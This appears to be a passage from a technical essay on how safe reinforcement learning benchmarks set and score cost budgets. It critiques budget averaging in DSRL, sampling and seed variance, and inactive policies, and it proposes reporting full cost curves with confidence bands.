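The same authors use self-driving cars to argue the other side. Pedestrians are unpredictable and sensors are imperfect, so perfect safety is sometimes impossible and the realistic aim is to minimise unsafe behaviour. Safety Gym's button tasks have a simple version of this problem. Objects called gremlins move quickly around the floor, and the robot incurs a cost if it touches one, even if the gremlin ran into the robot. With a budget of zero, one such collision makes a policy count as unsafe, just as driving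 through every hazard would.

Avoiding every violation reduces a robot's return more on some tasks than on others. In OmniSafe's results for the running humanoid, one algorithm had a mean cost of 0.00 and 96 per cent of the highest return of any constrained algorithm. A limit of zero would reduce return only slightly there, so there seems to be little reason to allow 25. On the car's button task, the lowest mean cost of any algorithm was 6.24, and that algorithm had a negative return. All the algorithms were trained for a limit of 25, so one that aimed for zero might do better. But no algorithm in these results would meet a limit of zero on that task, so the benchmark would have no winner.

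Stooke and colleagues also mention that some violations can be tolerated if the constraint already includes a safety margin. If a robot has to stay a metre away from people and 20 centimetres would be enough, a few steps at 90 centimetres do no harm. The designer could instead set the distance at 20 centimetres and allow no violations. Both versions protect people, but they may rank policies differently, because only the first penalizes a robot that often passes at 90 centimetres.

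A budget of zero therefore doesn't remove the arbitrary choice, because the designer still has to decide what counts as a violation. SafeVLA-Bench allows no violations, yet the re-scoring showed that its safety rates still depend heavily on the force limit. A zero budget is easiest to defend when the violation is a clear event, such as an injury or a broken glass, and much harder when it is a step inside a painted circle or a force slightly above a limit borrowed from another source.

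The table lists the limits discussed here. The fourth column shows how much of an episode a robot could spend in violation if every unsafe step cost 1.

| Source | Limit | Steps per episode | Share of steps | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues (Safety Gym) | 25 | 1,000 | 2.5% | none given |
| Stooke and colleagues | 10 to 200 | 1,000 | 1–20% | none given |
| SafePO | 25 | 1,000 | 2.5% | none given |
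| OmniSafe | 25 | 1,000 | 2.5% | none given |
| Tomilin and colleagues (CRAX) | 25 | 200 to 2,000 | 1.25–12.5% | none given |
| Li and colleagues, running | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% | difficulty of the task |
| Li and colleagues, navigation | 20, 35 or 40 | 1,000 | 2–4% | difficulty of the task |
| *SaFormer* | percentiles of recorded costs | depends on the dataset | depends on the dataset | costs found in the data |
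| Fan and colleagues (SafeVLA-Bench) | no violations, with force limited to 200 N | depends on the task | 0% | force limit adapted from a standard on contact with people |

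## Averaging results over three budgets

A designer who can't justify any single budget can score every method at several. The best-known benchmark that does this is DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. But DSRL then averages the results from its three budgets and applies one pass mark to the average, so the reader still gets a single verdict.

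### How the score works

DSRL tests offline learning, in which a program learns only from recorded episodes. It has 38 tasks: 21 from Safety-Gymnasium, eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym and nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive. To make the recordings, Liu's team trained policies under many budgets and kept more than 75,000 episodes, ranging from cautious to reckless.

The paper's supplement gives the budgets as 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two. At each budget, the team trains a method with three random seeds and runs each policy for 20 episodes, which makes 180 episodes per method and task. They divide the mean cost by the budget to get the normalized cost, then average it over the three budgets. They also average the reward, after rescaling it so that 0 and 1 are roughly the lowest and highest returns seen on the task. A method counts as safe on a task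 if its average normalized cost is below 1, and the safe method with the highest average reward ranks first.

Liu and colleagues wanted to know how well a method works under different requirements, which can't be measured with a single budget. The strictest budget is hard because few of the recorded episodes meet it and many others earn high rewards at a high cost. At the loosest budget, many episodes meet the limit and few earn high rewards by exceeding it.

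They compare the average to the area under a curve, which summarizes how well a classifier does at every possible cutoff. The comparison is loose because three budgets give only three points on a curve, and researchers normally report the area as a score without setting a pass mark.

The protocol has lasted, and Bai and colleagues still averaged over three budgets in 2026.

### A hidden budget of 34.3

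Some methods ignore the budget altogether. The simplest is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, good and bad alike. Its mean cost $C$ is the same whichever budget the evaluator has in mind, so its score on a Safety-Gymnasium task is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{C}{20}+\frac{C}{40}+\frac{C}{80}\right)=\frac{C}{34.3}$$

The number 34.3 is the harmonic mean of the budgets 20, 40 and 80, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For a policy that ignores the budget, the three tests are therefore equivalent to one test at 34.3. The harmonic mean is lower than the ordinary average, 46.7, because dividing by a smaller budget gives a larger number. The budget of 20 contributes four-sevenths of such a policy's score, 40 contributes two-sevenths and 80 contributes one-seventh. With budgets of 10, 20 and 40, the equivalent single budget is 17.1.

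When the results are averaged, a policy counts as safe if its mean cost is below 34.3 and unsafe if it is above, though nobody argued for a budget of 34.3. This threshold separates policies that have the same results on the three separate tests, since any policy with a mean cost between 20 and 40 fails the strictest test and passes the other two.

Multiplying the published scores for behaviour cloning by 34.3 gives the costs they imply. Six tasks fall in this range:

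| Task | Score | Implied mean cost | Verdict | Budgets met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPush1 | 0.61 | 20.9 | safe | 40 and 80 |
| CarPush2 | 0.90 | 30.9 | safe | 40 and 80 |
| PointPush2 | 0.91 | 31.2 | safe | 40 and 80 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.95 | 32.6 | safe | 40 and 80 |
| PointButton1 | 1.05 | 36.0 | unsafe | 40 and 80 |
| CarGoal2 | 1.05 | 36.0 | unsafe | 40 and 80 |

The cloned policy for PointGoal1 would also fail at 25, the usual budget for policies that learn by trial and error.

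These costs are inferred, because the paper reports only the averages. In the journal version, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe the spread beside each score as the standard deviation over all 180 episodes. A policy with a cost of 32.6 would score 1.63, 0.81 and 0.41 at the three budgets, so the spread should be at least 0.5, but the published figure for PointGoal1 is 0.07. The team probably averaged over budgets first and then measured the spread between seeds. If they instead scored cloning at only one budget, the implied costs would change. Another team later ran cloning on CarGoal2 and got a mean cost of 33, close to the inferred 36.

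A third team's run on CarGoal2 shows how easily the safety label can change. In *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024) trained their own cloned policy and got a score of 0.78, which implies a cost of about 27 and changes the verdict on cloning from unsafe to safe. If both teams had published a verdict for each budget, both would have failed cloning at 20 and passed it at 40 and 80.

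### When the method does respond to the budget

Most of DSRL's methods produce a new policy for each budget, so their costs can differ across the three tests. The average then lets a low cost at one budget make up for a high cost at another, much as the mean-cost rule lets a clean episode make up for a bad one. Four invented methods show what can happen on a Safety-Gymnasium task:

| Method | Cost at 20 | Cost at 40 | Cost at 80 | Average normalized cost | Verdict | Budgets met |
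|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows each budget | 19 | 38 | 76 | 0.95 | safe | all three |
| Ignores the budget | 34 | 34 | 34 | 0.99 | safe | 40 and 80 |
| Too high when strict | 24 | 46 | 40 | 0.95 | safe | 80 only |
| Too high when loose | 18 | 38 | 100 | 1.03 | unsafe | 20 and 40 |

The first and third methods have the same score, although the first meets every budget and the third meets only the easiest. The fourth meets two budgets, including the hardest, but is the only one to fail. An operator who needs a cost below 20 could use the first or the fourth, but the verdicts would rule out the fourth.

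Averaging does make it harder to win by tuning a method to one budget or publishing only the budget that suits it. However, Liu's team tuned the safety settings of their own baselines at a single budget of 40, which is the middle budget for Safety-Gymnasium and the loosest for the other tasks. Reporting the three results separately would also guard against both practices, and it would keep the information that the average discards.

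### One hundredth over the line

Liu and colleagues describe CDT, the constrained decision transformer, as the most balanced of the methods they tested. In the main results of the 2023 paper, CDT averages a cost of 1.01 and a reward of 0.48 over the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. A more cautious method, a version of behaviour cloning that copies only the recorded episodes within the budget, averages a cost of 0.60 and a reward of 0.27.

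By these averages, the cautious cloner ranks first despite earning 44 per cent less reward than CDT, because CDT's average cost of 1.01 is just over the pass mark of 1. If every budget were 2 per cent higher, the same CDT episodes would average 0.99 and CDT would rank first.

The choice of tasks matters about as much as the budget. The averages above cover 15 of the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Over all 21, CDT has an average cost of 1.06 and an average reward of 0.54, while the cautious cloner has a cost of 0.75 and a reward of 0.34. CDT would then need budgets more than 6 per cent higher to count as safe.

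CDT's average makes it look closer to safe than it is on most tasks. It counts as safe on nine of the 21 tasks, compared with 17 for the cautious cloner. Its average is near 1 only because very low costs on some speed-limit tasks, such as 0.01 for HalfCheetah, offset scores of 1.6 and above elsewhere. A family average therefore lets low costs offset high ones twice, first across budgets and then across tasks.

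The second kind of offsetting remains even when there is only one budget. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) uses DSRL's 38 tasks but scores each method against a single cost limit. On the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, one baseline averages a normalized cost of 0.98 and is safe on four, while another averages 1.02 and is safe on five. The paper prints the number of safe tasks beside each average, so readers can see where the average and the count disagree.

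### Counting safe tasks at each budget

Chemingui's team counted safe tasks at six levels of strictness. Their method, CAPS, trains one policy to maximize reward and another to minimize cost. At each step, both propose an action. CAPS discards any action whose predicted future cost, added to the cost so far, would exceed the budget, then takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. If neither action fits, it takes the one with the lower predicted cost. Changing the budget affects only the choice between the two actions, so the team could test all six levels without retraining. CDT was the natural comparison because it doesn't need retraining either.

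The team built CAPS on two existing learning algorithms, IQL and SAC+BC. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 38, on which each method is safe.

| Budget for Safety-Gymnasium | Budget for the other tasks | CAPS (IQL) | CAPS (SAC+BC) | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 20 | 10 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 30 | 15 | 31 | 29 | 19 |
| 40 | 20 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 60 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 22 |
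| 80 | 40 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

Both versions of CAPS beat CDT in every row, by between four and 13 tasks. No choice among these budgets would reverse that result, which makes it much stronger evidence than a win on the average. The ranking of the two CAPS versions does depend on the budget. IQL leads at budgets up to 40 and 20, and SAC+BC leads from 60 and 30 upwards, though by only one or two tasks.

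Under the usual three-budget average, CAPS with IQL is safe on 34 of 38 tasks. That is more than in any row of the table, including those for the benchmark's own three budgets, where it is safe on 28, 33 and 33 tasks. At least six tasks that count as safe on average therefore appear to be unsafe at a budget of 20, the strictest of the three, though a task or two of the difference could be chance if the team ran new episodes for the sweep. A reader who saw only the average would overestimate how many tasks are safe at that budget.

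At budgets of 10 and 5, CAPS with IQL is safe on fewer than half the tasks. Chemingui and colleagues call this reasonable because DSRL's designers had higher budgets in mind. That is a fair defence of the algorithm, but it doesn't help an operator whose robot has to meet such a strict budget.

### The move to stricter limits

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests only at those stricter limits, with a budget of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the rest. It takes these limits from earlier work by Zheng and colleagues on FISOR, a method that tries to avoid every violation instead of staying within a total. The paper describes its procedure as the standard DSRL protocol, although the procedure replaces DSRL's three budgets with one.

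For a policy that ignores the budget, the highest cost that counts as safe falls from 34.3 under the old average to 10 under the new limits, or from 17.1 to 5. The same behaviour therefore gets a normalized cost 3.4 times as high.

Keswani's team tested 26 of the 38 tasks. Their own method, FOCAL, is safe on all of them, and so is FISOR. Five older methods appear in both their results and those of Liu and colleagues:

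| Method | Safe tasks out of 26, average of three budgets (Liu and colleagues) | Safe tasks out of 26, budget of 10 or 5 (Keswani and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 17 | 10 |
| CPQ | 16 | 12 |
| COptiDICE | 6 | 2 |
| BCQ-Lag | 4 | 1 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2 | 0 |

CDT has the most safe tasks of the five when results are averaged over the three budgets, and CPQ has the most under the stricter limits. CPQ's lead is a weak reason to choose it, because nine of its 12 safe tasks are driving tasks on which it earned slightly less than the lowest recorded return.

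The two columns come from separate training runs, so the limits can't explain every difference. They probably do explain both tasks that cloning lost. Its old scores on CarGoal1 and on CarRun, a Bullet-Safety-Gym task, were both 0.33, which implies costs of 11.3 and 5.7. The original policies would have failed at limits of 10 and 5 even without retraining.

CDT changed in both directions, going from safe to unsafe on nine tasks and from unsafe to safe on two. A stricter limit can't make an unchanged policy safe, so on those two tasks CDT must have behaved differently, either because it was given a lower budget as input or because the new training run turned out better.

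The effect of the budget is easier to separate from differences between training runs with a method called LSPC, because it ignores the budget. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced LSPC in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* and say that they score it at three budgets only for consistency with other work. On an easy driving task with sparse traffic, the version of LSPC that seeks reward scored 0.46 in their test, which counts as safe and implies a mean cost of 7.9. In the later test by Keswani and colleagues, LSPC scored 1.57 against a budget of 5, which counts as unsafe even though it also implies a mean cost of 7.9.

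The winner on that task changes too. FISOR's mean cost is about 2.6 in both papers, and its rewards match to two decimal places on all nine driving tasks, so both teams probably used the same FISOR results. When results are averaged over the three budgets, LSPC and FISOR both pass, and LSPC wins with a reward of 0.71 against 0.38. At a budget of 5, LSPC fails and FISOR has the highest reward of the methods that pass. LSPC's reward was only 0.50 in the second run, but it would still have won if it had passed.

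Koirala's team found LSPC safe on all 26 tasks, while Keswani's team found it safe on 15. If Koirala's team used DSRL's usual budgets, an original LSPC score must be below about 0.29 to pass under the stricter limits of 10 or 5, and 15 of the 26 scores are. The stricter limits alone would therefore produce a drop of the same size.

But the two sets of 15 tasks differ. The re-scored results and the new runs have the same pass-or-fail outcome on only 16 of the 26 tasks. On CarButton1, where a small car has to press buttons, LSPC's implied cost was about 4 in the original results and 34 in the new run. A change of budget can't explain this gap, because a cost of 4 passes at a budget of 10 and a cost of 34 fails even at 20.

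## Telling a real ranking from sampling error and inactivity

Whatever the budget, two teams can get very different costs for the same method, as they did for LSPC on CarButton1. A recorded cost depends partly on chance, both in training and in which episodes the evaluator ran. It can also be low because the robot hardly did anything.

### How often a failing policy passes

Policy A from the invented example has a cost of 300 in a tenth of its episodes and no cost in the rest. Its true mean cost is 30, so it should fail at a budget of 25. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 episodes. One bad episode gives an average of 15 and two give 30, so A passes if it has at most one. The chance of that is

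$$0.9^{20} + 20 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{19} = 0.12 + 0.27 = 0.39$$

A therefore passes in 39 per cent of such tests. Whenever it passes, its high return also puts it first.

The standard error is the typical distance between a sample average and the true mean. It equals the standard deviation of the episode costs (90 for A) divided by the square root of the number of episodes. The table lists A's chances alongside the sample sizes of some benchmarks.

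| Episodes | Standard error of A's mean | Chance that A passes at 25 | A benchmark with this sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 39% | Liu and colleagues, per trained policy and budget |
| 50 | 13 | 43% | Fan and colleagues, per kitchen task |
| 128 | 8 | 26% | Tomilin and colleagues, per trained policy |
| 200 | 6 | 21% | Fan and colleagues, per LIBERO suite |
| 1,250 | 2.5 | 2% | none of these |

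(The chance rises between 20 and 50 episodes because 50 episodes can include four bad ones and still average 24.)

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average. Narrowing it to ±5, the distance between A's true mean and the budget, takes $(1.96 \times 90 / 5)^2$, or roughly 1,250 episodes. Policy B has a cost of 20 in every episode, so a single episode would give its mean exactly. Policies with rare, severe costs need the most testing, but a small test may not show this. In 12 per cent of 20-episode tests, A has no bad episode, so its estimated standard deviation and the width of the usual interval are both zero.

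The verdict on real policies can change in the same way. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), a study of image-based warnings for simulated cars, tested three trained race-car policies from 50 starting states each, then from another 50. Their mean cost was 39.6 in the first test and 22.6 in the second, so at a budget of 25 they fail the first and pass the second. Of the 150 episodes in each test, 20 had a cost above 100 in the first and 11 in the second.

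Test results carry this uncertainty even when a method has a mathematical guarantee. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its method selects has an expected cost within the budget. The costs in its plots are averages over a finite number of episodes, so they could fall slightly above the budget even if the expected cost is within it, and a plotted cost below the budget would not confirm the theorem.

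Running extra episodes until the average falls within the budget makes the problem worse, because A has a 90 per cent chance of passing after its first episode. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a sequential test for comparing robot policies, which lets the evaluator check results as they arrive and stop early without raising the error rate. The test needed up to 70 per cent less evaluation than standard tests with a fixed sample size, and it separated policies sooner when it used partial progress on the task instead of success or failure. Cost totals may not bring the same gain, because a few extreme episodes can make their average very noisy.

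Pass rates also have sampling error, as do whole cost curves, which need confidence bands. On LIBERO-Goal, X-VLA had 150 safe episodes out of 200 and SimVLA had 142. If the two sets of episodes were independent, the 95 per cent interval on this four-point lead would be about ±9 points. SimVLA's lead of at least five points without force violations has an interval of about ±5 points. The ranking does reverse in these recordings, but the reversal may not hold for the policies in general.

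### Variation between training runs

Running more episodes improves the estimate for one trained policy, but it doesn't show how another training run of the same algorithm would turn out. *Same Label, Different Interface* (2026), a robot-learning study, tests each policy in 128 simulated environments but counts the results as one observation, because they all describe the same policy.

Suppose the true mean costs of policies from different seeds have a standard deviation of $\sigma_s$, and the episodes of any one policy have a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$. With $K$ seeds and $m$ episodes per seed, the standard error of the algorithm's mean cost is

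$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{Km}}$$

Running more episodes per seed shrinks only the second term. If $\sigma_s$ is 10 and $\sigma_e$ is 90, three seeds with unlimited episodes give a standard error of 5.8, while ten seeds with 38 episodes each give 5.6.

To test how many seeds are enough, Tomilin and colleagues trained their algorithms 20 times on each of eight tasks. On average, the 95 per cent interval was plus or minus 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. At that rate, a mean cost of 25 from three seeds would have an interval from 15 to 35. This is only a rough guide, because the percentages average over reward and cost. Results from three seeds can also look more certain than they are. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20.

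Repeating an experiment can change the count of safe runs. Tetteh and Fleming trained one version of their method twice, with the same settings and the same five seeds. In the last epoch (a block of 20,000 training steps), four of the five runs in the first set were within the budget of 25, compared with three in the second. Averaged over the last ten epochs, four runs in the first set and all five in the second were within budget, so which set looks safer depends on the averaging period. For a version of PPO-Lagrangian with two seeds, the mean cost was 20.9 in the last epoch and 41.4 over the last ten.

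Episodes can also depend on one another. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tasks, a robot does one job after another without a reset, so each job starts from whatever state the last one left. Treating the jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty. The paper recommends using whole runs as the unit of analysis or correcting for the dependence, but warns that these corrections can be unreliable with few runs.

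### Starting both policies from the same states

An evaluator can remove some of the noise from a comparison by running both policies from the same starting states. If a layout puts a hazard directly between the robot and its goal, both policies will probably have a high cost there, and subtracting one cost from the other cancels the shared part. If each policy's costs have a standard deviation of $s$ and the two sets of costs have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the difference in means over $n$ shared starts is

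$$s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

At a correlation of 0.8, 100 shared starts are as informative as 500 separate ones. If the correlation is zero, sharing the starts makes no difference.

For yes-or-no verdicts, only the starts on which the two policies get different verdicts affect the comparison. X-VLA's lead of eight safe episodes could come from eight such starts, all in its favour, which would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. It could also come from 60 such starts that split 34 to 26, which would be weak evidence that X-VLA is safer. Fan and colleagues used the same starts for these two policies, but the published totals don't show how many produced different verdicts. The nine kitchen policies form two groups with different starts, so policies from different groups can't be compared start by start.

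Two policies given the same seed don't always get the same start. Tetteh and Fleming found that Bullet-Safety-Gym doesn't reproduce a start from its seed, so they ran 200 episodes per policy there to reduce the noise. MetaDrive can redraw the traffic at every reset, so two policies may get the same road with different cars. It also carries some state from one episode to the next when the same simulator runs several in a row. Tetteh and Fleming fixed the traffic and created a new simulator for each episode, after which five repeated episodes gave identical results.

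Shared starts don't reduce variation between training runs. Matching the training seeds may not help either. *Same Label, Different Interface* reuses seed numbers across its conditions but treats the policies as independent, because the same number doesn't produce the same stream of random events in each condition.

### One seed in three, or two in three

Tetteh and Fleming mainly asked whether CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence, could warn a learning car of collisions. Their method gives the car a small reward bonus for how closely its view matches descriptions of safe driving. A confidence gate shrinks the bonus when CLIP scores the safe and unsafe descriptions almost equally. They tested the gate on a simulated race track with 200 barriers and a budget of 25, training three seeds with the gate and three without.

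| Seed | Cost at end of training, with gate | Cost at end of training, no gate | Cost in 50 test episodes, with gate | Cost in 50 test episodes, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 23.2 | 53.9 | 24.7 | 46.4 |
| 123 | 44.2 | 23.4 | 50.1 | 18.0 |
| 456 | 24.1 | 43.2 | 35.5 | 54.5 |
| Mean | 30.5 | 40.2 | 36.8 | 39.6 |
| Seeds over 25 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

At the end of training, removing the gate raised the number of seeds over budget from one to two of the three. To check whether this could be luck, the team used a permutation test, which divides the six final costs into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways and counts the divisions that favour the gate at least as much as the real one did. Six do, so the p-value is 0.30. Even if the three gated runs had had the lowest costs, the p-value would have been 1/20, or 0.05, so an experiment of this size could hardly have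 produced strong evidence.

The count of seeds over budget is also sensitive to the choice of budget and episodes. At a budget of 24, two of three seeds would be over budget both with and without the gate. The test episodes give the same tie at the original budget of 25, and the difference in mean cost falls from about 10 to 3.

### Low cost from doing very little

On the race track, none of the trained policies completed even one of the route's seven stages. Across six methods, mean cost had a correlation of 0.978 with the distance the car travelled, so low cost mostly meant little movement.

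That correlation comes from only six averages, and it is mostly due to two methods that drove much further than the rest. The other four travelled between 1.9 and 2.3 units, but their mean costs ranged from 16 to 39. Across 950 individual episodes, the correlation was only 0.382. Dividing cost by distance doesn't resolve the question, because a car stuck against a barrier adds cost at every step without moving.

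The choice of baseline also reversed one result on this track. With a version of the gate tuned to the track, 8.0 per cent of episodes had a cost above 100, compared with 2.5 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian with closely matched settings and two seeds, and 18.3 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian with different settings and three seeds. Tetteh and Fleming call the comparison "uninformative about safety". That seems right, and more seeds alone wouldn't make it informative while no car can drive the route.

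The method did better in MetaDrive's densest traffic, where the team trained ten seeds with it and ten without. The share of episodes with a cost above 100 fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent, a reduction with a 95 per cent interval of 3 to 22 points. But when the team repeated the method with the same settings and five seeds, the share was 27.6 per cent. Inactivity may also explain part of the reduction. With the method, 28.6 per cent of episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2 per cent without it.

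The simplest check for inactivity is to report task success beside cost. Return is less reliable. In one race-track method, the CLIP bonus made up 63.6 of the 63.9 points of return logged in training, so almost none of the return came from driving. In MetaDrive, mean return and mean cost had a correlation of −0.995 across 36 runs, so return added almost no information beyond cost. Stages completed or distance travelled would be more informative.

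Another check is to calculate safety rates using only episodes in which the robot touched something. When Fan and colleagues did this, no policy's rate on any suite changed by more than 3.8 points. Inaction therefore explains little of the policies' scores, although a robot that touches one object and then freezes would still count as active.

Leaving out episodes can distort a comparison, especially if the filter depends on the outcome. Excluding the MetaDrive episodes with no cost and a low return would cut the method's advantage from 12 points to about 6. But this filter removes only episodes with no cost, so it makes both sets of policies look more dangerous, especially the set that loses more episodes. A filter based only on distance would avoid this bias.

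Counting only successful episodes hides much of the danger. In Fan's data, 58 per cent of failed episodes broke a safety limit, compared with 22 per cent of successful ones. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-7B was the only policy whose successful episodes were all safe. All its violations came in failed episodes, and including those gave it the lowest safety rate of the 18 policies, 85.5 per cent.

Counting only the episodes in which a policy moved can still favour one that avoids difficult starts. Suppose one policy attempts 50 easy and 50 cluttered layouts and hits something in 20 of the cluttered ones, while another attempts only the easy layouts and hits nothing. Their violation rates are 20 per cent and zero, but on the layouts that both attempted, each has a rate of zero. Refusing to move may also be the right decision when the path is blocked, and a policy gets no credit for it if those episodes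 are removed. Fan's team keeps every episode and publishes the shares that were safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures, so a policy that stays still has a large share of safe failures.

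## Reporting the whole cost curve instead of one verdict

An evaluator who keeps the cost of every episode can publish results for all budgets at once, so that readers can look up the one that fits their application. This takes five steps:

1. Record each episode's total cost, along with its return, whether the robot completed the task, its starting state and the training run that produced the policy.
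2. Plot each policy's pass rate against the budget. The pass rate changes only at costs that some episode had, so nobody has to choose which budgets to plot.
3. Mark the budgets where two curves cross.
4. List the leading policy in each interval between those budgets. If the benchmark uses the mean-cost rule, list its winners too.
5. Print mean return or task success beside the list.

Existing software doesn't always log the cost of each episode. When Tetteh and Fleming plotted how cost changed during training, they could show only the mean for some runs because OmniSafe's logs lacked these figures. Step-by-step costs are also worth keeping, because a final total doesn't show when cost built up. For one policy per task, Tetteh and Fleming plotted the running total in each of 40 episodes and found that the worst navigation episodes accumulated cost over much of their length.

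For the three invented policies, the list looks like this:

| Budget | Pass rates of A, B, C | Highest pass rate | Winner by the mean-cost rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to just under 5 | 90%, 0%, 0% | A | none |
| 5 to just under 15 | 90%, 0%, 50% | A | none |
| 15 to just under 20 | 90%, 0%, 50% | A | C |
| 20 to just under 25 | 90%, 100%, 50% | B | B |
| 25 to just under 30 | 90%, 100%, 100% | B and C | B |
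| 30 to just under 300 | 90%, 100%, 100% | B and C | A |
| 300 and above | all 100% | all three | A |

The returns to print beside it are 20 for A, 15 for B and 10 for C. A reader with a limit of 22 can choose B under either rule, while one with a limit of 100 has to decide whether A's higher return is worth one very bad episode in ten.

For tasks that a robot either completes or doesn't, it is useful to plot a second curve showing the share of episodes that succeed and stay within the budget. A robot that never moves has a pass rate of 100 per cent at every budget, but its second curve is zero throughout.

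If a paper gives only averages, readers can still list the winners under the mean-cost rule. For the four algorithms that Li and colleagues trained for a limit of 20, the averages on the HalfCheetah speed task give these winners:

| Budget | Winner | Return |
|---|---|---|
| below 14.52 | none | – |
| 14.52 to just under 20.25 | RLSF | 2,316 |
| 20.25 to just under 20.78 | PbCRL | 2,565 |
| 20.78 and above | PPO-Lagrangian | 2,803 |

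At the limit of 20, RLSF ranks first despite having the lowest return of the four. The list shows that it loses the lead once the limit rises by a quarter of a unit, and that PbCRL leads over a range of only half a unit. Those margins are probably smaller than the variation between training runs.

### How far the curve could be wrong

A curve from a limited number of episodes is only an estimate. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far it is likely to be from the truth. Write $\hat F(d)$ for the recorded pass rate at budget $d$ and $F(d)$ for the rate that unlimited episodes would give. For $n$ independent episodes, *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the inequality as

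$$\Pr\Big[\sup_{d}\,|\hat F(d)-F(d)|>\varepsilon\Big]\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The symbol sup means the largest gap at any budget. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a band that contains the whole true curve with at least 95 per cent confidence:

$$\hat F(d)\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

| Episodes | Width on each side |
|---|---|
| 20 | 30 points |
| 100 | 14 points |
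| 200 | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points |

The band works for any distribution of costs. Reeve (2024) recounts in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* that the first version of the inequality dates from 1956 and that Massart found the best possible leading constant in 1990. The episodes must be independent and come from the same source. Episodes pooled from three training runs don't meet this condition, so the band applies to one trained policy and not to the algorithm that produced it.

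With 100 episodes for each of A, B and C, the bands must extend about 15 points above and below the measured pass rates for all three to hold together with 95 per cent confidence. A's lead at budgets below 20 is then secure, since its true pass rate is at least 75 per cent and C's is at most 65. B's lead over A at budgets of 20 and above is uncertain, because B's true pass rate could be as low as 85 per cent and A's as high as 100. Separating these two bands would take about 960 episodes per policy.

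The same data are much stronger evidence when the evaluator chooses a single budget before the test. Suppose that budget was 22. All ten failures at 22 belong to A, and the chance of that would be about 0.0008 if A and B were equally likely to fail. The band is wide because it has to hold at every budget, which is a good reason to name one budget in advance even when publishing the whole curve.

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) uses an exact one-sided limit for robot performance that is always tighter than the DKW version, though only by about one point at 20 episodes. The limit was tested on five simulated tasks, with 100 limits calculated per task, each from 40 episodes. Between 91 and 97 of the 100 limits held on each task, while the unadjusted curve was too optimistic about half the time.

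Reeve's own result tightens the limit more where the pass rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent, because sampling error is smaller there. If the evaluator decides before the test to consider only budgets of 20 and above, B's 100 passes out of 100 put its true pass rate in that range at 97 per cent or more, compared with 88 per cent under the one-sided DKW limit. Restricting the range to defensible budgets therefore makes the estimate more precise and the comparison simpler.

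None of these bands limits how much a failing episode can cost. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) applies the DKW inequality to percentiles, which an evaluator can find by picking a percentage and reading the matching range of costs from the band. B's lower limit is 86 per cent at a budget of 20, so at least 86 per cent of its episodes should cost 20 or less. To limit the mean, the evaluator also needs to know the highest possible cost. If an episode can cost up to 1,000, the other 14 per cent could all cost that much, and B's mean could be as high as 153, even though every recorded episode cost 20.

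### A single summary brings the choice back

Readers who compare many policies will want one number per curve. The obvious one is the area under the curve from a budget of zero up to some largest budget $D$. An episode with cost $c$ passes at every budget from $c$ to $D$, so it adds $D-c$ to the total, or nothing if $c$ is above $D$. Averaging over $n$ episodes gives

$$\int_0^D \hat F(d)\,\mathrm{d}d \;=\; D-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(c_i,D)$$

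The area is therefore $D$ minus the mean cost, with every cost above $D$ reduced to $D$. For the three policies:

| Policy | Mean of min(cost, 50) | Area up to 50 | Mean of min(cost, 300) | Area up to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 45 | 30 | 270 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 20 | 280 |
| C | 15 | 35 | 15 | 285 |

With $D=50$ the order is A, C, B, and with $D=300$ it is C, B, A. A comes first whenever $D$ is below 150, and C whenever it is above. B never comes first, even though it alone has the highest pass rate at budgets between 20 and 25. Once $D$ is at least as large as every recorded cost, ranking by area gives the same order as ranking by mean cost. $D$ determines how much A's ten bad episodes count, so choosing it matters as much as choosing the budget did.

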